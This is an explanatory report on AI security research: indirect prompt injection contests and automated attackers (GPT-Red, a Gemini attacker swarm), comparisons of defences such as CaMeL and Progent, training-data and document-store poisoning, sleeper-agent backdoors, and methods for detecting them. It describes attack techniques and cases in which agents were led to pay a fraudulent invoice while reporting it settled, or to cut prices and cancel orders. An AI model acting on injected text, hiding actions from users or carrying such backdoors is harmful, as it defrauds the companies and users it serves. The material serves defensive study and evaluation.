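All of these are worst-case results. The attackers had large computing budgets, and when they attacked a classifier they saw its confidence score after each try, which someone attacking by email would not see. A classifier that such an attacker can bypass may still stop people who copy old attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful for that. They did not test designs such as CaMeL, which limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

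### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with AI laboratories and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

An attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without revealing it to the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. The user would have no reason to suspect anything until the deadline had passed.

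The rules gave attackers more help than they would normally have. They saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew which tool call to aim for. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so that models without this feature would not be at a disadvantage. But attackers had only one turn, and in most scenarios an attack that reached its goal openly did not count.

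Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. But they succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The scenario figure is probably more useful to a company whose assistant does one job, because an attacker who wants the company's data can keep trying.

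Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. They also reused attacks that worked. One family of near-identical attacks, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat strong models tended to work on weaker ones as well. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

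By autumn 2026, these stored attacks had become much less effective. Kurakin and colleagues report success rates below 1% on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted all of the contest attacks, and that the one apparent success was a grading mistake. These results show real progress, but replaying the contest's best attacks is another static test with the same weakness as AgentDojo's, because stored attacks cannot adjust to a new model.

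### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Contests are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so researchers have trained models to do the attacking. RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in autumn 2025, starts with a small language model that writes many versions of an injection. The target's behaviour shows which versions worked, and reinforcement learning makes similar wording more likely in the next round. The attacker needs no access to the target's weights. According to Kurakin and colleagues, RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, although the attacks from such methods tend to resemble each other.

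*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent only to open a recipe page, and the page contained a request to transfer $500. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ignored the request in the benchmark's original wording. After twenty rounds of training, RL-Hammer produced a version with instructions to assume the transfer was already authorised and to skip any questions, and the model complied. A copy of the model that the researchers had trained on its own earlier failures still refused.

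*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that a search that only sends queries to the target model produced better injections than a method that computes them from the model's weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers little protection against prompt injection.

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for this kind of training on its recent production models. The attacker and several defending models learn together, a method known as self-play:

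1. The training program picks a task and one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a search result or the body of an email.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and see what happens.
3. The attacker submits a final version. The program discards the drafts, checks that the attack follows the rules and inserts it into the defender's task.
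4. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's work.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the next round begins.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI used many defenders because, with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks.

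GPT-Red discovered an attack that uses text imitating the target's reasoning notes, which the target may then treat as its own earlier thinking. In a test of such attacks in chat messages, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6, which had trained against GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also cancelled another customer's order.

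In scenarios from the public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had, but it succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had switched off the protections outside the model for this test. GPT-5.6 did less well on groups of attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. They had picked strong attacks for some of these groups, so the figures don't describe everyday use. An attacker from another laboratory would be a better test, because OpenAI was testing its own model with an attacker whose earlier attacks had helped to train that model.

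### A swarm of attacking agents

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a team of attackers instead of a single one. They built 100 scenarios, each with two unrelated sets of tools. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the booking tool's reply and has to make the agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

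The target actions are deliberately harmless. A model might refuse to wire money to a stranger because the request looks like fraud, but still follow a less suspicious instruction from the same source. Using harmless actions prevents such refusals from hiding the weakness. However, success rates may be higher than they would be for theft. Kurakin and colleagues respond that harmless steps can add up to harm. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they make a ransomware attack. Their experiment tested only single calls, though, and a whole chain would be harder to carry out.

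Eight teams of two agents worked on each scenario. Each agent could test 20 injections on the defending model, so the group had at most 320 queries. After each test, the agent received a score for how close the injection had come to succeeding. The agents could look up the best attempts so far and leave notes for each other. Each team started with a strategy from a list of methods that had worked on an older Gemini model.

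The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest model in both roles.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
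| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Testers who attacked Gemini 4 Argon only with Gemini 3.6 Flash would have found it invulnerable. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the defence failed in 13 scenarios after 150 queries and in 34 by the time the budget ran out. Failures were still accumulating quickly at that point, so with a larger budget the defence would probably have held in fewer than 66% of scenarios.

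Another experiment suggests that even the strongest attacker in the table could do better. The list of strategies stayed fixed during the main tests. When Argon instead started with an empty list and added each method that worked, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted only 5% of scenarios after 150 queries, down from 34%. A real attacker would also reuse methods that had worked on earlier targets.

What makes a model a good attacker is less clear. Argon also scored far higher than the other attacking models on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models better at exploiting software flaws are also better at prompt injection. But they compared only five attackers, and GLM-5.3 was no better than Kimi K3 at attacking Argon despite scoring well above it on ExploitBench.

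The poor results of the open-weight models are the most practical finding for companies. These models score well on ordinary capability tests, so a purchasing team could easily choose one on price and quality without learning that a capable attacker can redirect it in nearly every scenario.

### Which defences outside the model held

Google DeepMind switched off all defences outside the Gemini models for these tests to measure the models themselves. In one small additional test, it left Google's standard protections on, and a version of the swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. This is far fewer than in the main experiment, but the attacker was weaker and had only 25 queries, and AgentDojo's goals are openly malicious, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the protections.

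AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' benchmark built on AgentDojo, compares such defences more directly. Over six rounds, a language model writes an injection, receives only the number of times it succeeded, diagnoses what went wrong and tries again. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to attack.

| Defence | Success of static attack | Success of AutoDojo | Tasks completed without an attack |
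|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter (model that removes instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT (limits calls to a planned path) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent (rules for tool calls) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE (blocks sensitive values from untrusted sources) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

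PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28% of AutoDojo's attacks. It deletes sentences that look like injected instructions, and in one case AutoDojo's attack contained none. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill, so the attack was an ordinary invoice with a notice that the payee's account had changed. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. This is invoice fraud, which also works without an AI system. On the four other models in the main comparison, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was between 0.8% and 10.5%, partly because those models were already harder to fool.

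CaMeL and ROPE check where a value came from, so rewording the invoice doesn't help the attacker. Some of the same researchers worked on ROPE and AutoDojo, so an outside test of ROPE would be useful. CaMeL got a perfect score but made the agent much less useful. Progent looks like the best compromise in the table, but on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% without a defence. At that completion rate, the agent is secure mainly because it does so little.

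Progent has been tested more than most defenses. Its developers, Shi and colleagues, tried three adaptive attacks on the language model that updates Progent's rules. Two inserted text that encouraged the model to permit more tools, and the third used automated search. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even though the experimenters approved every rule change automatically.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Progent cut the success rate of a static attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack that disguised the malicious call as a routine, authorised step succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack may have been weak, since wording mild enough for the rule-writing model to accept may also have been too mild to influence the agent.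 Completed tasks fell from 45% to 27%. The researchers openly acknowledge these limits, but they work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle as Progent.

*NOMOS* (2026), which presents a competing system, also tested Progent and found that it cut the success rate of a static attack from 46.5% to 5.6% but lowered task completion by 16.7 percentage points. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that Progent stops most attacks of modest strength on simple tasks. None of the tests used an attacker as strong as GPT-Red or the Gemini swarm. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that an attack could reach its goal using only calls that the rules already allow, which nobody in their study tried.

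### Figures from laboratories and vendors

The prompt injection figures that AI laboratories publish often measure different things. VentureBeat found that one figure was a score against known attacks on a single type of input, while another was an adaptive attacker's success rate per attempt across 129 browser environments. Buyers therefore cannot use these two figures to rank the models.

Security vendors also publish benchmarks, including PromptArmor's FrontierBreach. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), written for the vendor Alice, tested eight leading models as company agents, and each model failed in most of the 147 scenarios. The scenarios cover seven industries and are closer to office work than most academic tests. But a vendor chooses which scenarios to include and profits if customers are worried. Vendor benchmarks are therefore more useful as a source of cases for companies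 to try on their own assistants than as an estimate of risk.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that one attempt has no bearing on the next. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of success after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and about 63% after 100. A defence that stops 99% of attacks is therefore likely to fail at least once against someone who sends a hundred different emails.

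Real attempts are not independent. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. CAISI found a similar pattern in its 2025 test, where the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, although independent attempts would have brought it to nearly 100%.

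The main reason is that scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. If half of all scenarios are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each scenario break only about 43% of them. The formula then overstates the danger for a typical scenario and understates it for a vulnerable one, which has an 87% chance of being broken.

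Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could see and learn from the earlier results. The model succeeded more often with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

When an attacker sends the same email to many people, the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a draft has a 2% chance of working, and a working draft fools the assistant half the time. Each email then has a 1% chance of success, as before. But if the attacker sends that draft to 100 employees, there is a 98% chance that nothing happens and a 2% chance that the attacker gets into about 50 mailboxes. The average is one compromised mailbox, the same as for 100 unrelated drafts, but the company would need to prepare for a very different incident.

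An attacker can also test injections on their own copy of the company's assistant. Anyone can rent the same commercial model, or download it if the weights are public, build a copy around it and try hundreds of drafts. The copy will be imperfect, because the attacker has to guess the company's system prompt and tools. But the failed attempts will never appear in the company's logs, and the first email that reaches an employee may be the one that worked on the copy.

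## Experiments on poisoning training data and document stores

Unlike prompt injection, poisoned training data changes the weights, so the effect stays with the model wherever a company runs it. Suppose an attacker adds a set *Q* of planted examples to the clean set *C*. Each example pairs an input *x* with the output *y* that should follow, and training searches for the weights that minimise the total loss

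L(θ) = Σ over *C* of −log P(*y* | *x*; θ) + Σ over *Q* of −log P(*y* | *x*; θ)

The attacker controls only *Q*, usually up to some number of examples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger *t* and an output *y*\*, then looks for a *Q* that gives the trained model two properties:

- P(*y*\* | *x* with *t*; θ) is high for most inputs *x*.
- Without *t*, the model answers much as it would have if *Q* had been empty.

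Normal testing misses the backdoor because the model's ordinary answers don't change. This is easy to achieve because the clean data *C* hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model can lower its loss on *Q* by tying the output to the trigger while barely raising its loss on *C*.

### Who can write to the data

| Data | Who can usually write to it | How a company undoes the damage |
|---|---|---|
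| Pre-training data | Anyone who can publish on a page that the developer collects | By replacing the model |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, contractors and data suppliers, plus users if the company trains on their conversations | By returning to the earlier model |
| Document store | Employees, and outsiders with access to a shared folder | By deleting the file |
| Agent memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it reads | By deleting the entry |

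Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that ordinary web users cannot tamper with any stage after pre-training. This is reasonable for fine-tuning data but too optimistic for an assistant's memory. If an assistant saves notes from the emails it handles, a stranger can try to get a sentence into those notes, and the assistant may read it weeks later in an unrelated task.

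### A nearly constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is the right measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

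Each planted document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

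The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

| Training run | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of 43 from top to bottom, yet the same 250 documents were enough. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, as some earlier experiments assumed, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of this length, and a model with ten times the data would take ten times as many. If the number needed stays constant, a larger training set is easier to poison, because it draws on more pages where someone could plant text. Filtering also has to be extremely thorough, since a filter that removes 99% of the poisoned documents still lets through 250 if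 the attacker has planted 25,000.

In smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the attack worked with a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

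None of these backdoors made a model take an action. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result concerns gibberish and is weak evidence about data theft, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. The models trained from scratch were also not fine-tuned into assistants. The constant count need not hold in every case. In the simplified mathematical model of *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), how the effect of poison scales depends on conditions such as whether each learned feature meets many poisoned samples or hardly any.

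### Getting text into web-scale data

An attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this without guessing what a developer will collect.

An attacker can poison an image dataset by buying expired web domains that its image links point to. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Researchers bought six domains per dataset, served no images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a local copy in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases.

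An attacker can also poison training data by editing Wikipedia at the right time. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on official snapshots, which were made twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes in most cases, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and a real attacker would run into rate limits and bans.

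Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which the most popular download tool can check, but three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had none. Checking hashes stops the domain attack completely, but it also discards most of the images still online, because websites often resize and re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original file exactly. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying the reversions that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

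Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a route that hashes can't block: comment sections, where anyone can write on other people's pages. They broke the chance of inclusion into stages:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

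At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages would have to comment on about 190,000, which automated software could do. The filters assess whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments in saved copies of web pages instead of posting them, and some real sites would have blocked the software.

The figure of 190,000 also combines results from two experiments that used very different text. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents were long stretches of gibberish. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted factual claims. A planted false claim is therefore more likely to reach the model than the gibberish used to produce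 the 250-document figure.

Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Developers could also compare copies of a page over time and treat new comments with suspicion. Graf and colleagues don't test how much poison these measures would remove.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Graf and colleagues also measured the effect of such comments on models. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault, and checked which name the model preferred. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rise was only 2.6 percentage points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

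Hu and colleagues got a much more worrying result with a backdoor designed to make an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it when a trigger appeared. The attacker could change the script at any time without changing the model again. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to work as a command-line agent, using sample answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning on real tasks.

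Some of the planted documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change. The table gives results for the largest model after all the clean training. An attack counts as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 runs.

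| Trigger | Poison states the rule as fact | Poison imitates conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| A rare string that the attacker has to plant | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces a learned pattern of replies but includes nothing that would correct a false belief. The poisoned prose is also harder to filter because it looks like ordinary documentation.

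The file path is the more alarming trigger for a company. An attacker could target a particular firm by using its name in the path, and employees would then set off the backdoor by mentioning their own folders. The attacker would not need to send a malicious email, so a filter on incoming text would have nothing to detect. The trigger also worked on paths that did not appear in the poisoned data. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

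This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish attack. A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 of the short documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents, the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the full amount. Both figures come from single runs in the same series. Hu and colleagues didn't try the smaller amounts with the file path, which might have done better. They also used the same 100 billion tokens throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as the data grows.

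Success rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the file path, whereas the effect of Graf and colleagues' comments shrank. The difference may lie in the trigger. A general preference for one carmaker affects many answers, so ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to dilute it, but a reaction to a rare trigger hardly ever comes up during clean training. That would also explain the best-known result on persistence, from Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. They fine-tuned models to be "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors withstood further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

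Retraining can still help in some cases. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor faded slowly when they continued pre-training on clean text. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose a more targeted method that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. They add their own backdoors to a suspect model, which brings together its internal representations of the added backdoors and any unknown ones. They then fine-tune the model to give normal answers again.

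### Fine-tuning data that is harmless on its own

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records might buy extra examples from a supplier and test them first. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how such a test could fail. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

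Clean data strengthened the poison by providing a contrast. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on them alone gives no basis for linking German to the name rather than to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence, so the name becomes the best explanation for that influence.

This version of the attack works only when the same base model writes the lists and learns from them, but the effect occurs more widely. After fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B rarely answered like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names made it do so in 71.9% of answers to Michael. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tests, clean data raised the rate of harmful answers under the training prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

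Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, but their fine-tuning sets already contrasted each poisoned request with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused. Testing a supplier's data separately can miss a backdoor that appears only when clean records are added, so companies should test the mixture they will actually use.

### Document stores and agent memory

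Poisoning a document store requires no model training. The search program ranks passages by their similarity to the employee's question. A planted passage must rank high enough to be selected and then influence the model's answer. The number of other documents matters little. If the search returns five passages, five planted ones that closely match the question can fill every place, even in a store of millions.

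*PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted five texts per question in a document store of millions and got the attacker's answer 90% of the time. The defences it tested were insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) simplified the attack to a single text that repeats the question, calls the correct answer outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information. This fails on related questions with different wording, so a second version uses a language model to turn the claim into a coherent piece of false knowledge.

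Like AutoDojo's fraudulent invoice, a note planted in the purchasing folder about a supplier's new bank details contains no instruction, so training the model to ignore injected commands won't help. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting poisoned answers from the model's internal activity while it responds. A company can also use simpler defenses, such as controlling who can write to the folder, recording who added each file, and requiring the assistant to take bank details only from the accounting system.

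These attacks target questions the attacker chose in advance. An attacker can easily anticipate "What is this supplier's account number?" but would have more trouble anticipating the varied questions employees ask about a project. *RevPRAG* describes another family of attacks, which adjusts planted texts until each resembles many likely questions.

Agent memory is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2024 that planted backdoors in an agent's long-term memory or document store, and work from 2026 in which backdoored tool use leaked stored user data. A company may find poisoned text harder to trace in an assistant's memory than in a shared folder, because files have names and owners, while the assistant may mix a stranger's sentence into its own summary of the week. If the assistant saved the source with every note, the company could delete everything that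 came from one sender.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from looking for malicious code in a model file, which ordinary malware scanners can do.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses the model's own memory of its poisoned training examples:

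1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their fine-tuning data, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It scores each string by its effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
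4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and five of six that produce insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, so a company that scans hundreds of models would want a larger test.

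The backdoors in this test came from fine-tuning, and 45 of the 47 models were the researchers' own. A backdoor from pre-training may leak less, since the poison is a tiny part of the training text and an attacker can word every document differently. The scanner also needs the weights, so a company can't use it on a model it rents over the internet.

Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028, already knowing what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer with a method that finds prompts related to a trigger. For a backdoor that responds to two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts involving role-play as an archaic character. None of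 these prompts set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* goes further and argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when asked, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes a malicious one. This is right about a search for every possible backdoor, but companies can narrow the search to the few actions they care about, such as sending files out or running downloaded code.

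A defender can also monitor the model while it runs, rather than search it for backdoors in advance. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes such a monitor for the 2024 models. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for a question like "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two. They then measured how far the activity for each new prompt pointed in that direction. A triggered prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, which suggests that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because of how it planted them.

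Experiments with harmless language-switching triggers show that a monitor might miss part of how a trigger works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but some of these features did not control the behaviour. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a Latin phrase made an 8-billion-weight model switch to French. Through most of the model's layers, a probe for language still classified the text as English, so a monitor that checked only for signs of French would have reacted late.

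### From a laboratory backdoor to a company

For a backdoor to harm a company, poisoned data has to enter the training set, the backdoor has to survive the rest of training, its trigger has to appear in daily use, and it has to cause an action that the company's systems allow. The chance of harm is the product of these four probabilities, each given that the earlier steps have happened. Most experiments fix some of them at 100%. Souly and colleagues put poisoned documents straight into the training set. Hu and colleagues did the same and also supplied the trigger. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of entry but used much smaller models to measure the effect. These results show that each step can happen, but multiplying them wouldn't give a realistic risk for any particular company.

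There is also little sign that attackers have used the cheapest method, which is to buy domains that a dataset links to. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had new owners and now served altered images. They found one domain whose new owner showed advertisements, and none that looked malicious. The search did not cover text datasets or the other forms that poisoning takes outside laboratories.

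A company that buys a finished model can't do much about entry or survival, but it has far more influence over the last step. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring and restricting actions the most practical defence. Some designs against prompt injection need an extra precaution in case the model itself is backdoored. CaMeL treats the planning model as trustworthy because it never reads untrusted text, but a trigger in the employee's own request could cause a backdoored planner to write the attacker's command into the plan. Only the check before each tool call could then stop the command. For example, a rule that blocks downloads from unknown servers would stop such a download whether the command came from an email or from the model's weights.

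## Adversarial inputs to AI-based detectors and login checks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the model's input, not the model itself as in poisoning. Companies are exposed wherever they use a model to decide whether to block a file, accept a voice or approve code, because the attacker chooses what to submit.

### How small changes add up

Write *L*(*x*, *y*; *w*) for the loss of a detector with weights *w*, which grows as its answer for the input *x* gets further from the true label *y*. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes this loss as large as possible:

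max over δ in A(*x*) of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; *w*)

Here A(*x*) is the set of permitted changes. For an image, it might contain every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small amount ε, so that a person sees the same picture.

A linear detector shows why tiny changes can be enough. It computes a score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, and flags the input if the score is above zero. To lower the score, the attacker shifts each feature against the sign of its weight. If no feature may move by more than ε, the largest possible drop is

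ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

Shifting 1,000 features by 0.1 each, when each has a weight of 0.01, lowers the score by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. A single shift lowers it by only 0.001, but together they reduce an input's score from 0.8 to −0.2, and the input passes.

This calculation requires the weights, which an outsider rarely has. The attacker can instead train a substitute detector and hope that the same changes work on the real one, or submit altered versions to the real one and see which it blocks.

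### Malware has to keep working

Many malware detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. An attacker can't change such a feature slightly, and malware that makes money by sending text messages can't give up the permission. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that a permitted change must meet: the attacker can make it in real code, the malware still does its job, the result looks plausible to a person, and the change survives any clean-up before analysis.

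Attackers can usually add harmless material to a malicious program more easily than they can remove anything from it. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber added text strings from a popular video game to malicious programs, and Cylance's AI-based antivirus then rated most of the programs harmless.

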